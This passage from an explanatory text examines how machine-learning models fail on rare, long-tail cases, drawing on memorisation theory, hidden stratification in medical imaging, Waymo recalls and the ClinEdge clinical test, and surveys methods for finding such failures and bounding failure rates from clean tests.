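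$$\text{share of new photographs of an unseen kind} \approx \frac{N_1}{n} = \frac{20{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000} = 2\%.$$

This works because exactly 20,000 of the million photographs show a kind of scene that appears in none of the other 999,999. A new photograph compared with the whole million is in nearly the same position as one of the million compared with the rest, so it has about a 2% chance of showing a kind of scene the data lacks. If users take another 10 million photographs, about 200,000 will show kinds of scene that the model never trained on.

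The estimate assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the data. An estimate made from photographs that users chose to post would describe future public photographs but not the users' private albums. The estimate also depends on how finely someone divides photographs into kinds. A model can still be right about a new kind that resembles a familiar one.

### The long tail

A dataset has a long tail when many kinds of case are each rare but together make up a sizeable share of the data. In *AstroConcepts* (2026), a collection of astrophysics texts labeled with the concepts they cover, 78% of the concepts have fewer than 50 examples.

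The standard mathematical model of a long tail is the Zipf distribution, in which the second most common kind occurs half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives an example with 50,000 kinds and a sample of 50,000 cases. Kinds that appear only once make up about 17% of the sample, so about 17% of new cases would be of kinds the sample lacks.

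Doubling the sample to 100,000 would lower that share only to about 12%. Roughly two-thirds of the added examples would be of the 1,000 most common kinds. The average number of examples of a kind halfway down the list would rise from 0.18 to 0.35, so most samples would still have no examples of it.

### How accuracy rises with frequency

Researchers reported in 2023 and 2024 that a model's accuracy on a concept tends to rise with the logarithm of how often the concept occurs in the training data. If going from 100 to 1,000 examples adds 5 percentage points, gaining another 5 requires a total of 10,000 examples.

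*Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) found the same pattern in models that match pictures with text. The researchers counted how often the captions in LAION-400M, a web dataset, mention each of 1,000 ImageNet categories. They also trained a model on examples in which rare concepts made up a larger share than in the original data. It did better on rare categories than a standard model trained on twice as many examples, and almost as well on common ones. Developers can therefore partly compensate for rare cases without collecting new pictures.

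The rise can be steep in medical notes. *SNOMED CT Concept Recommendation from Masked Clinical Context* (2026) tested models that suggest entries from a standard medical vocabulary to fill a gap in a clinical note. The table gives results for the best model, a simple one that matches words.

| Training notes containing the concept | Test cases | Right concept among the top ten suggestions | Median rank of the right concept |
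|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1,641 | 7.7% | 991 |
| 3–10 | 2,739 | 16.6% | 174 |
| More than 10 | 8,429 | 43.9% | 14 |

Rare concepts may also be harder in other ways, so frequency probably doesn't explain the whole difference. In *AstroConcepts*, models did best on concepts with 50 to 500 examples, better than on the most common ones.

A model may also have trained on the right information without learning enough from it. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) tested whether small language models could tell a sensible use of a rare word from a wrong one. The researchers then took a sentence containing the word from the training data and added it to the input. This raised one model's accuracy by 10 to 13 percentage points for words that had appeared fewer than eight times in training, but it made results worse for more common words.

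### What training does with a few examples

Rare cases contribute little to the average loss that training reduces. If 20 of the app's 900,000 training photographs show people laughing behind diving masks, a model that got all 20 wrong would lose only about 0.002 percentage points of accuracy. The model can therefore finish training with a rule that works for nearly everything else but fails on all of these photographs.

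Such a rule is a shortcut if it relies on something that usually accompanies the right answer but isn't the reason for it. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a shortcut in a model for detecting collapsed lungs, built from a dataset of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the model's mistakes and found that many of the collapsed lungs it missed were in patients without a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition.

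In the test set, 80% of the patients with a collapsed lung had a drain. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without one. The model had probably learned to use drains as a sign of a collapsed lung. Because drains are a treatment, the model did worst on untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis because a collapsed lung can kill if left untreated.

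Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call it hidden stratification when one label covers several distinct kinds of case that nobody has labelled separately, and the overall score hides a failure on one of them. A model they examined had found 98.1% of 643 hip fractures, but only 90% of the 38 subtle fractures and 91.1% of the 81 cervical ones, which run through the neck of the thigh bone.

A model's performance on a condition can also depend on how visible the condition is and how accurately it was labelled. In a dataset of limb X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal", metal implants accounted for only 11% of the abnormal cases, but the model detected them almost perfectly (an AUC of 0.98). It did much worse on degenerative joint disease (0.76), which accounted for 43%. Implants are easy to see, whereas the signs of joint disease are subtle, and only 60% of the joint disease cases were originally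 labelled abnormal.

In the photo app, "happy" covers party laughter, quiet contentment and grins behind diving masks. The company can calculate a separate score for each only if someone has thought to separate them. Existing records may not help. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that, for medical images, the cases a model fails on don't always match the information developers have.

### When a model has to memorise

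Engineers usually regard memorising as a fault. Feldman argues that when data has a long tail, a model can't reach the best possible accuracy without memorising some single examples. A model memorises an example's label to the extent that it gets the example right only because it trained on it:

$$\text{memorisation} = P(\text{right} \mid \text{trained with it}) - P(\text{right} \mid \text{trained without it}).$$

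Suppose one of $n$ training examples is the only one of its kind. If that kind makes up about one in $n$ future cases, learning from the example will noticeably improve accuracy. But the kind might be so rare that the example will never be useful, and nobody can tell which is true from a single example. A training method that ignores all such examples therefore loses the useful ones too, and in a long-tailed distribution their combined effect on accuracy is substantial.

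Feldman's theorem puts a number on the loss. If $m_1$ is the expected number of once-seen training examples that a model gets wrong, then

$$\text{error} \geq \text{best possible error} + \tau_1 \times m_1,$$

where $\tau_1$ is the average share of future cases that belong to a kind seen once. In the example with 50,000 kinds, $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$. If there are ten equally common labels, a model that only guesses on the once-seen examples gets 90% of them wrong, so its extra error is about $0.17 \times 0.47 \times 0.9 \approx 7\%$. The best possible error is about 15%, which comes from kinds that aren't in the data at all.

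The argument assumes that the training method isn't given the frequency of each kind in advance, that the label for one kind can't be worked out from other kinds, and that learning one example helps with others of the same kind. It also assumes that labels are mostly right, in which case it extends to memorising some wrong ones. *Long-Tail Theory under Gaussian Mixtures* (2023) shows that the separate kinds matter, because if each class is a single group with some noise, a model can reach the best accuracy without memorising its odd examples. The app's model might not need to memorise the laughing diver either, if it can recognise the laugh from other faces.

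*What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) tested the theory by training 2,000 models, each on a random 70% of ImageNet. It gave each picture a memorisation score, which is how much more often models got the picture right when they had trained on it than when they hadn't. About 32% of the training pictures scored at least 0.3. Removing these pictures lowered test accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by 2.6 points.

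That is a small difference, but the memorised pictures included mislabelled ones, which are presumably useless. Feldman and Zhang found more direct evidence by matching training pictures with test pictures. For 1,462 test pictures, 2.9% of the total, the chance of a right answer depended noticeably on particular memorised training pictures. For 1,298 of these, it depended on just one, which usually looked similar. This supports the theory, though the effect covers only a small part of ImageNet. Memorising played a much smaller role on MNIST, whose handwritten digits vary much less.

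Limiting memorisation therefore lowers accuracy. Some developers deliberately limit it with training methods that protect the privacy of people in the data. Feldman cites an experiment in which such a method lowered accuracy on pictures of house numbers from 92.8% to 82.7%, and other work in which accuracy fell more for groups with fewer examples.

### Borderline cases and extreme values

Borderline cases such as the crying bride may have no correct label until the company chooses a rule, so more examples may not help. A high error rate on such photographs comes partly from disagreement among the raters, so it isn't evidence of missing data.

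Extreme values cause a different problem because the model has to extrapolate, or apply a rule outside the range where it learned the rule. Suppose the app's beauty scores rise steadily from 4 to 7 as a photograph's brightness goes from 20% to 60% of the maximum. A model that extends the straight line would give a completely white picture a 10. Another model, whose scores level off at 7, would fit the training data equally well. More photographs of ordinary brightness wouldn't help choose between the two models, and both are wrong about the white picture.

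Flooded roads are an extreme condition for a self-driving car. In April 2026 an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), published by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and, as an interim remedy, kept its cars from driving in places and weather with a high risk of flooding on faster roads.

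The report doesn't explain why the software continued driving, so extrapolation is only one possibility. The car had detected the water, so a failure to recognise it can't be the whole explanation. The problem was also hard to fix permanently. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its San Francisco service in November after several cars got stuck on flooded streets in a storm.

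### Hard patient cases

Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, tested seven AI systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Fable 5, on 32 real patient cases, mostly involving bones and joints. They included only cases with a feature that experienced doctors expected to defeat pattern matching, such as an easily missed second fracture or a medical history that conflicted with the X-ray. All but one case came with an image. A surgeon graded the answers against what had happened to each patient, and 19 other doctors reviewed the grades.

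The seven systems passed 47 of 224 attempts, or 21%. The best passed 8 of the 32 cases and the worst passed 5, a difference that could be due to chance. All seven failed the same 11 cases. On one hip X-ray, they all missed the same second fracture. On 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most systems picked the same wrong option. Because the systems often made the same mistakes, asking a second one would have given a patient little protection. No system expressed uncertainty about a case it failed.

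Sharma and colleagues suspect that the systems share these failures because they have similar training data. That is plausible, but the researchers had no access to the data. Cases that are hard for everyone would produce the same pattern, and no doctors took the test for comparison. The results also depended on the question format. For the six scenarios that appeared both as multiple-choice and as open questions, 16 of the 42 verdicts changed between formats.

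The researchers warn that the failure rates "should never be read as everyday error rates", because they chose the cases for their difficulty. If such cases made up 1% of patients, and a system were right about 21% of them and 95% of the others, its overall accuracy would be $0.01 \times 21\% + 0.99 \times 95\% \approx 94.3\%$. The researchers also didn't measure how rare the cases are, so ClinEdge is better evidence about hard cases than about rare ones.

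### Where scale and reasoning have helped

Stronger models have narrowed some gaps, including the one between Hindi and Yoruba in Anthropic's exam results. A larger dataset contains more examples of most kinds of rare case, even if their share stays the same, and a stronger model may apply what it learned from common cases to rare ones. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised rare examples can also help a model with combinations it hasn't seen.

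Reasoning before answering helps most when a model already has the knowledge and needs to combine it. It helped DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp with low-resource languages, but most of those translations still failed. In ClinEdge, the systems failed on most cases even at their highest reasoning settings. Reasoning may still have helped, but Sharma and colleagues didn't test lower settings for comparison.

### Robotaxis in unusual situations

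Robotaxi fleets drive so many miles that they regularly encounter rare situations. In October 2025, when NHTSA began investigating how Waymo's cars behave near school buses, the fleet was covering about two million miles a week. At that rate, something that happens once in a million miles happens about twice a week. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the cars kept encountering new and unexpected situations as the service spread to 15 American cities.

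Some of the documented failures don't look like the result of too few examples. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped for a bus but then set off too early. In August 2025 Waymo had released software with a new way of predicting what other road users would do. It sometimes calculated that the car was blocking the bus, and a feature meant to keep cars out of the way of buses then made the car drive on. The cars had recognised the buses, so the failure came from how two parts of the software worked together. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

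Waymo finished installing a fix in November 2025, but the incidents continued. In January 2026 a car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a bus and sent a remote worker a message asking whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past, according to the preliminary account by the NTSB, the US transport-accident investigator, in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents had happened after it, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

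Remote workers were also part of the problem when a power cut affecting up to 130,000 customers darkened San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025. Fortune (2025) describes cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, treating them as four-way stops. But the cars sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go, and so many requests came in at once that a backlog built up. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) adds that the power cut disrupted mobile networks.

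The cars could usually handle one dark traffic signal, but they had trouble with thousands on the same day. Calculations about rare cases assume that the cases occur independently. Storms and power cuts cause many at once, and a backup that works for isolated cases can then fail.

Roadworks are the clearest example of cars not recognising a situation. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 Waymo vehicles that could enter freeway construction zones at speed. In six events in Phoenix in April 2026, cars failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them. In May, seven cars near San Francisco drove between cones into closed lanes. The report gives two possible causes for the May events: the software failed to recognise the construction zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

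Waymo's overall safety record is still good. By Waymo's figures, its cars had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, with 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. An insurance industry institute studied about 50 million earlier miles and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers, although Waymo's rate in Austin was higher than theirs (Benzinga, *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities*, 2026). Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. Stopped school buses and closed freeway lanes account for very few of those miles, so a car can handle them badly without much effect on the average.

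## Finding rare cases before users meet them

Since averages hide these failures, engineers have to look for them directly. They can start from expert knowledge, the data, the model's mistakes or what happens after release, and each starting point misses different cases.

### Testing combinations of known conditions

The simplest way to find rare cases is to start by asking people who know the subject. For the photo app, photographers and users could list conditions that might hide a smile or change how it looks, such as a surgical mask, dim light or a tilted head. The engineers then photograph happy people under those conditions and note which pictures the model gets wrong.

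Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations, which is a lot to stage. Software testers often settle for pairwise testing, in which every combination of two conditions appears in at least one test. For three conditions, four photographs are enough:

| Photograph | Mask | Dim light | Tilted head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

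For ten conditions, six well-chosen photographs can cover every pair. But none of the four photographs in the table shows a masked, tilted face in dim light, so testing with them would miss a failure that occurs only when all three conditions are present. The engineers should also photograph several people for each combination, because one face may be unusually easy. They will still miss any condition they don't think to test, such as a diving mask.

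Experts struggle to write complete lists of edge cases. *RE for AI in Practice* reports on 19 interviews with 20 people from companies and research organisations that work on self-driving systems. Gaps in the coverage of edge cases came up in 16 of the interviews. One participant said that guidelines can't be concise and also cover every scenario, and another said that each attempt to define edge cases uncovers more exceptions. For example, guidelines may not settle whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian. Even an instruction to mark only the visible parts of an object can mean different things to different raters.

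Deadlines and budgets make this worse. Participants described raters who skipped edge cases to meet quotas, and one team had cut its manual checks from 10% of labels to 5%. Participants recommended that raters take unclear cases to an expert, that teams write down each decision, and that every batch of labels include the version number of the guidelines raters followed. These are sensible suggestions from experienced people, but the study didn't test whether they reduce errors.

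### Finding cases the instructions don't settle

A language model can help to find borderline cases like the crying bride. In *Co-DETECT* (2025), an expert supplies draft labelling instructions and 500 to 1,000 texts. The system then works as follows:

1. A language model labels every text and gives a confidence score. Where its confidence is low, it explains what the instructions leave unclear and suggests a rule.
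2. A program sorts these explanations into groups of 10 to 20 similar ones.
3. A second language model writes a general description and rule for each group, and merges those that overlap.
4. The expert accepts, edits or ignores the rules, and the first model labels the texts again.

Ten people tried the system for about 45 minutes each on data from their own fields. Nine said it might help them discover edge cases they didn't know about, but four worried that it could overlook some. Five of the ten were co-authors of the paper, so the favourable opinions are weak evidence. Three participants also checked 41 texts and found that the suggested descriptions fitted 33 of them well.

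The researchers then measured whether the revised instructions improved a language model's labels, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of relevant texts a model finds with the share of its finds that are correct. F1 rose from 0.21 to 0.25 for hate speech, from 0.28 to 0.30 for negative emotions and from 0.03 to 0.33 for positive emotions. The last increase is so large because the model had rarely marked positive emotions that the original instructions didn't mention. The test compared the new instructions only with the old ones, so an expert revising the instructions by hand might have achieved as much.

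The method depends on the language model being uncertain about the rare cases. If the model confidently labels every crying bride "not happy", the expert may never see the problem.

### Flagging unfamiliar inputs

Engineers can also look for photographs that differ from the training data. An image model turns each photograph into a list of numbers before assigning a label, and similar photographs tend to get similar numbers. A program can measure how far a new photograph's numbers are from those of the nearest training photographs and flag the new photograph if the distance is above a threshold.

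Most flags may be false alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose 1% of new photographs are of a kind the training data lacks, and the program flags 95% of those and 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 photographs, it flags 95 unfamiliar ones and 495 familiar ones, so only 16% of the flagged photographs are unfamiliar.

The model may also label an unfamiliar photograph correctly, so a person has to review the flagged photographs, as with the phone-typing recordings. Missed cases are harder to notice. The photograph of the crying bride looks much like thousands of other wedding pictures, so the program might not flag it. If the model has learned to use only mouths, the hospital bed around a smiling patient may barely change its numbers.

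### Grouping the model's errors

Engineers can look for patterns among the labelled photographs that the model got wrong. Programs can group similar mistakes so that a person can describe what each group has in common, such as "happy people in masks".

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) does this with a type of model that first predicts named attributes, such as "blonde hair", and then predicts the label from them. The program finds the attributes that most influence the model's wrong answers and groups the errors by the model's scores for those attributes. It then lists the attributes that best explain why each error is in its group.

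They tested the program on four datasets, each with two groups on which models were known to do badly. For each known group, they checked the ten most typical members of the best-matching group the program had found. The table gives the share of those ten that belonged to the known group. Domino is an earlier error-grouping program, and k-means is a standard grouping method that ignores errors.

| Dataset | Known weak groups | CB-SLICE | Domino | K-means |
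|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Land birds over water, water birds over land | 83% | 62% | 9% |
| CelebA | Blond men, women with heavy make-up | 84% | 64% | 12% |
| MetaShift | Cats outdoors, dogs indoors | 91% | 86% | 15% |
| MNIST-Sum | Pairs of 1s that aren't red, pairs of 2s | 100% | 41% | 8% |

The attributes can also correct an explanation that is too simple. The model classified about 80% of land birds over water correctly, so the water background alone doesn't explain why it mistook others for water birds. In one group of errors, the model had wrongly judged the birds to be medium-sized, and 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were water birds.

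CB-SLICE needs a dataset with labels for the relevant attributes. It found some previously unknown groups, but Konforti and colleagues could judge those only by looking at examples. Programs of this kind cannot find weaknesses on photographs missing from the labelled data.

When a group of errors shares an obvious feature, people can mistake that feature for the cause. Suppose all 20 mislabelled photographs in a group show people in hats. If the model labelled another 980 photographs of people in hats correctly, its error rate on such photographs is only 2%, and hats may have nothing to do with the mistakes.

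Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested how well people can work out where a model fails by looking at its errors. They asked 15 people to look at groups of errors from Domino and a similar program, and to describe where an object-detection model did badly. The researchers then found new pictures matching each of the 180 descriptions and measured the model's accuracy on them. People were more likely to be right with the programs' groups than with random errors. But a description that fitted more of the pictures in a group was not significantly more likely to be correct, and different people often described the same group differently. Engineers should therefore test each description on new photographs before they spend money on a fix.

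### Choosing what to label next

Engineers need labels to find errors, but labelling everything is too expensive. In active learning, they train a model on a small labelled set, apply a selection rule that uses the model to choose more examples, have raters label those, and train the model again. Active learning differs from active collection because the examples often come from a passively collected pool.

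The most common rules select examples for which the model's predictions are uncertain. In *How to Teach a Machine to Recognize Emotions (Part 1)*, Turcot describes how the company Affectiva did this with more than 2.8 million videos of faces. Its software flagged moments when its classification of an expression was uncertain, and trained people checked them. Turcot reports that accuracy was still improving at 100,000 examples, but gives no comparison with examples chosen at random.

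It is important to compare active learning with random choice because active learning sometimes does no better. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) cites a test of seven selection rules on long environmental recordings, in which one rule never beat random choice.

Uncertainty can be an especially poor guide to cases missing from the first labelled set. In *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, Silcock and Löwe (2026) simulated a search for hate speech against religious groups, which made up 1.34% of a collection of social media comments. They began with 100 labelled comments, of which 50 were hate speech, all against Muslims. Each selection rule then chose 100 more comments in each of ten rounds. The table shows the share of hate speech in a separate test set that the final model found, averaged over 25 runs.

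| Selection rule | What it chooses | Found, against Muslims | Found, against other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any comments | 49% | 17% |
| Least confidence | Comments the model is least sure about | 10% | 2% |
| Core-Set | Comments farthest from the labelled ones | 30% | 16% |
| Discriminative | Comments that a classifier can most easily tell from the labelled ones | 53% | 55% |

Silcock and Löwe explain that a model trained only on hate speech against Muslims confidently classifies hate speech against other groups as harmless. A rule that selects examples the model is unsure about will therefore rarely pick these. The discriminative rule, which doesn't use the model's confidence, selected 101 examples of hate speech, 94 of them against groups missing from the first training set. Core-Set doesn't use confidence either, but it did no better than random selection, and the reason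 isn't clear from the experiment.

Even the discriminative rule didn't produce a good classifier. With every rule, more than 80% of the comments that the final model marked as hate speech against a religious group were something else. In an easier task with news articles, all eight active-learning rules found 86% to 91% of the articles on a topic missing from the first set, while random choice found 56%. On that task, the discriminative rule gave a less accurate model than the least-confidence rule. The best rule therefore depends on the task, and a company should always label some examples at random for comparison.

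In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) found uncertainty more useful for a narrower task. A person confirmed whether certain mistakes in detecting toxic comments followed the same pattern, and the program looked for other mistakes that did. For several patterns, rules based on uncertainty worked well with only 2% to 10% of the available labels. Finding more examples of a pattern that someone has begun to notice is probably easier than discovering a pattern that nobody suspects.

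### Letting raters choose

*Evaluating Interactive 2D Visualization as a Sample Selection Strategy* (Vaaras, Airaksinen and Räsänen, 2026) compared three ways of choosing recordings to label. The first was random selection. The second, farthest-first, repeatedly picked the recording least like those already chosen. In the third, raters saw a map with similar recordings close together and clicked on whichever they wanted.

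Six people labelled the postures and movements of infants wearing motion sensors, and six others labelled emotion in speech recorded in a hospital unit for newborns. With each method, every rater gave 360 labels per task for the infant data or 400 for the speech.

The map was the best method for finding rare kinds of infant posture and movement. It also generally produced the most accurate models when the researchers combined several raters' labels. But some raters stayed in one part of the map and labelled few or no examples of some categories. Models trained on a single rater's infant labels were least accurate when that rater had used the map.

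Vaaras and colleagues also measured the risk of a bad result. They counted a miss if the rarest class made up less than half its usual share of the chosen recordings. For a class that is normally 2% of the data, that means less than 1%. They combined these misses with two other problems, inaccurate models and large differences between raters, into a risk score:

| Situation (lower is safer) | Random | Farthest-first | Map |
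|---|---|---|---|
| Infant movement, one expert | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| Speech emotion, one expert | 8 | 11 | 6 |
| All tasks and groups of raters | 105 | 110 | 126 |

The combined scores don't show how often each method missed the rarest class, although Vaaras and colleagues say such misses contributed to the map's high risk on the infant data. Each dataset had only six raters, so the ranking could easily change. The researchers suggest instructing raters to explore the whole map, which might keep its advantage with rare classes and reduce the risk.

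### Asking people to find mistakes

Rules that select examples by the model's uncertainty miss its confident mistakes. A company can instead use adversarial data collection, in which people search for inputs the model gets wrong. For the photo app, it could pay users for each photograph that the model labels "happy" with at least 95% confidence when raters agree that the person isn't happy.

*Is a picture of a bird a bird?* (Parrish, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reports on an open challenge of this type. For four months, participants searched a public collection of about 9 million pictures for wrong machine-made labels. They could choose from 23 labels, including "bird", "smile" and "nurse". Ten people submitted 10,668 different picture-label pairs.

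Raters in the United States, Canada and India then judged whether each label applied. For 38.5% of the pairs, neither "yes" nor "no" received two-thirds of the votes. Many of the supposed machine errors were therefore borderline cases, such as a whole roast chicken or a painting of a bird. Of the 1,035 pairs submitted for "smile", 261 were ambiguous.

That left 6,564 pairs with a clear answer. For 72.8% of them, at least one of six image models was wrong, and all six were wrong on 710. The raters most often explained those 710 failures by saying that the picture looked like something else, as a bat can look like a bird. Other pictures showed the object in an unusual form or against a misleading background.

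Participants were looking for failures, so the 72.8% isn't an error rate for ordinary pictures. It is also little guide to current models, since the six tested dated from 2015 to 2022. The search was uneven, with 26% of the submissions for "bird" alone. Ten people can show that a weakness exists, but the number of examples they find depends partly on what they enjoy looking for.

The challenge also shows why raters should check submissions without seeing the model's answer. When the researchers asked whether a machine's label was correct, instead of whether the label applied to the picture, the result changed for 35.8% of the pairs they tested both ways. Most of these changes were between a clear answer and an ambiguous one.

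### Generating and simulating rare scenes

Some scenes are too rare or dangerous to collect. The photo company could instead generate pictures of people laughing behind diving masks, but the pictures might all look alike, as the generated pictures of Indian cars did. A model could also learn the generator's quirks rather than what a laugh looks like behind glass.

Simulation is a standard part of developing self-driving cars. Engineers take a recorded journey or write a scene, then vary it, for instance by making a cyclist faster or floodwater deeper. The driving software controls a simulated car in each version, and the engineers look for collisions, near misses and broken traffic rules. One recording can provide thousands of tests without putting anyone in danger.

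Simulation results are only useful if the simulated world resembles the real one in the ways that matter. A simulator in which every driver obeys the traffic lights can't show how the car handles a driver who runs a red light. Engineers can replay real journeys and check that the simulated car brakes and steers as the real one did. A stronger check is to use the simulator to predict how often a new version of the software will brake hard, then compare that prediction with how often it does after release.

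This second check works much better for common events. Suppose a fleet drives two million miles a week. If hard braking happens once every 1,000 miles, the engineers can compare their prediction with about 2,000 events after a week. If a dangerous reaction to floodwater happens once every 10 million miles, they will see about one every five weeks. A simulator can therefore predict everyday driving well and still be wrong about the rare scenes engineers most need it for.

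Waymo's low crash rate is what we would expect if its testing before release works well, but we can't tell from it how much simulation contributed compared with road tests, careful mapping and remote workers. The school-bus failures are a reason for caution, because they began with a software update and whatever tests Waymo ran on that update did not prevent them.

### Handing over and keeping watch

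Some rare cases will reach users whatever the engineers do. A model can then abstain (give no answer) or pass the case to a person. The usual rule is to do either when the model's confidence is below a threshold.

Suppose the photo app labels 10,000 photographs and gets 400 wrong. If it abstains on the 1,000 it is least confident about, and these include 250 of the errors, the error rate falls from 4% to about 1.7% on the remaining 9,000. The other 150 errors remain because the model was relatively confident about them. Abstaining would have helped little in ClinEdge, where no system expressed uncertainty about a case it failed. Also flagging unfamiliar inputs can catch some confident mistakes, but it adds false alarms.

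The person who takes over has to be available and answer correctly. Waymo's remote workers had a backlog of requests during San Francisco's power cut. A wrong answer from a remote worker also led a car to pass a stopped school bus. Before relying on people, a company should test how they cope with many requests at once and how often they make mistakes.

After release, the company can track how often the model abstains, how many photographs it flags as unfamiliar and how often users correct each label. A sudden rise in any of these may reveal a new kind of photograph within days. Corrections are a biased sample, because they come only from users who notice a mistake and report it. The company should also have people label a random sample of recent photographs, including ones the model labeled with high confidence. These audits find common problems more easily than rare ones. An audit of 500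 photographs has only about a 5% chance of including a failure that happens once in 10,000 photographs.

### How much a clean test proves

If a model fails on a share $p$ of all photographs, the chance that it passes $n$ random tests without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, statisticians commonly ask which $p$ would make such a clean result only 5% likely:

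$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three, after 300 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 tests without a failure. If one of the 30,000 fails, the bound rises to about 1 in 6,300, and it would take about 47,000 tests in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 1 in 10,000.

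The tests must be independent and drawn at random from the target population. Thirty thousand frames from 300 videos may provide little more evidence than 300 independent tests, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. The correct answers must also be known, but raters who share a mistake will record the wrong ones. The result also applies strictly only to the version of the model that the company tested. To show that a robotaxi causes fewer than one death per 100 million miles, a company would need 300 million miles without a death. At two million miles a week, that would take almost three years, during which the software would change many times.

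A model with a low overall failure rate can also fail on every example of a rare kind of input. With 200 laughing divers among the app's 10 million photographs, a random test of 30,000 would include 0.6 of them on average. There is a 55% chance that it would include none, in which case the model could pass the test and still be wrong about every diver.

Engineers can learn more about divers by collecting 300 photographs of them, but they can't use a set of hard cases to estimate how often the model fails in everyday use. If the model gets 40% of hard cases and 1% of everything else wrong, its overall error is about 1.4% when hard cases are 1% of what users supply, and 4.9% when they are 10%. Engineers can't tell from the set how common hard cases are in use. The set can also make a new model look better than it is. If engineers collected the cases because the old model failed on them, the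 old model scores zero, and any model that makes different mistakes will seem to be an improvement.

Passing every known edge case is even weaker evidence that a model will handle unknown ones, because engineers have usually adjusted the model until it passes. Two teams can estimate how many kinds of failure are still undiscovered by searching separately and comparing their lists. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by catching, marking and recapturing animals. Suppose one team finds 50 kinds of failure, the other finds 40, and 20 are on both lists. The second team found 20 of the first team's 50, or 40%. If it found the same share of all kinds, there are $40 / 0.4 = 100$ in total. The teams have found 70 different kinds between them, so about 30 remain. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy ones.

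## Why a test set from the same source can miss these failures

Suppose the photo model's "happy" labels match the raters' on 96% of the company's 100,000 public test photographs. The model could still have all three kinds of problem.

Only about 10 of the test photographs are from hospitals, so getting all of them wrong would lower the score by 0.01 percentage points. If the raters count every polite smile as happiness, the test labels contain the same mistake as the training labels, and a model that copies the mistake scores higher than one that doesn't. The test set might contain two laughing divers or none, which is too few to measure how well the model handles them. A larger test set from the same source would only make the 96% score more precise.

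The company needs further assumptions to claim 96% accuracy on the private albums too. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that researchers should state these assumptions, look for evidence for and against them, and narrow the claim accordingly.

A test can even rank two sets of predictions in the wrong order. In *Recommendations as Treatments*, Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) used a version of the MovieLens film ratings with every missing rating filled in, so they knew the true errors. They then revealed about 5% of the ratings, imitating the mix of high and low ratings that people give. One set of predictions gave five stars to some one-star films, and the other gave five stars to the same number of four-star films. The first set had the larger true error but scored better on the revealed ratings.

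| Mistake in the predictions | True average error | Error on revealed ratings | Reweighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-star films predicted as five | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.102 |
| Four-star films predicted as five | 0.026 | 0.173 | 0.026 |

The worse predictions looked better because people rarely rate films they dislike, which left few of the one-star films in the test set. Reweighting fixed this, but Schnabel and colleagues knew how likely each rating was to be revealed. Nickel argues that with passive data there is often no way to estimate the true error, even with reweighting.

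### Several worlds that fit the same ratings

Suppose four people have rated some of three films:

| | Film A | Film B | Film C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lea | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Tom | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Mia | 3 | 5 | ? |
| Sam | 4 | ? | ? |

A possible world, in Nickel's terms, is a complete table that agrees with every observed rating and stays within a limit on complexity. The measure of complexity is the table's rank, which is the number of separate scales needed to reproduce it. In a rank-2 table, each film $i$ has two numbers, perhaps for how funny and how frightening it is, and each person $u$ has two numbers for how much they like those qualities:

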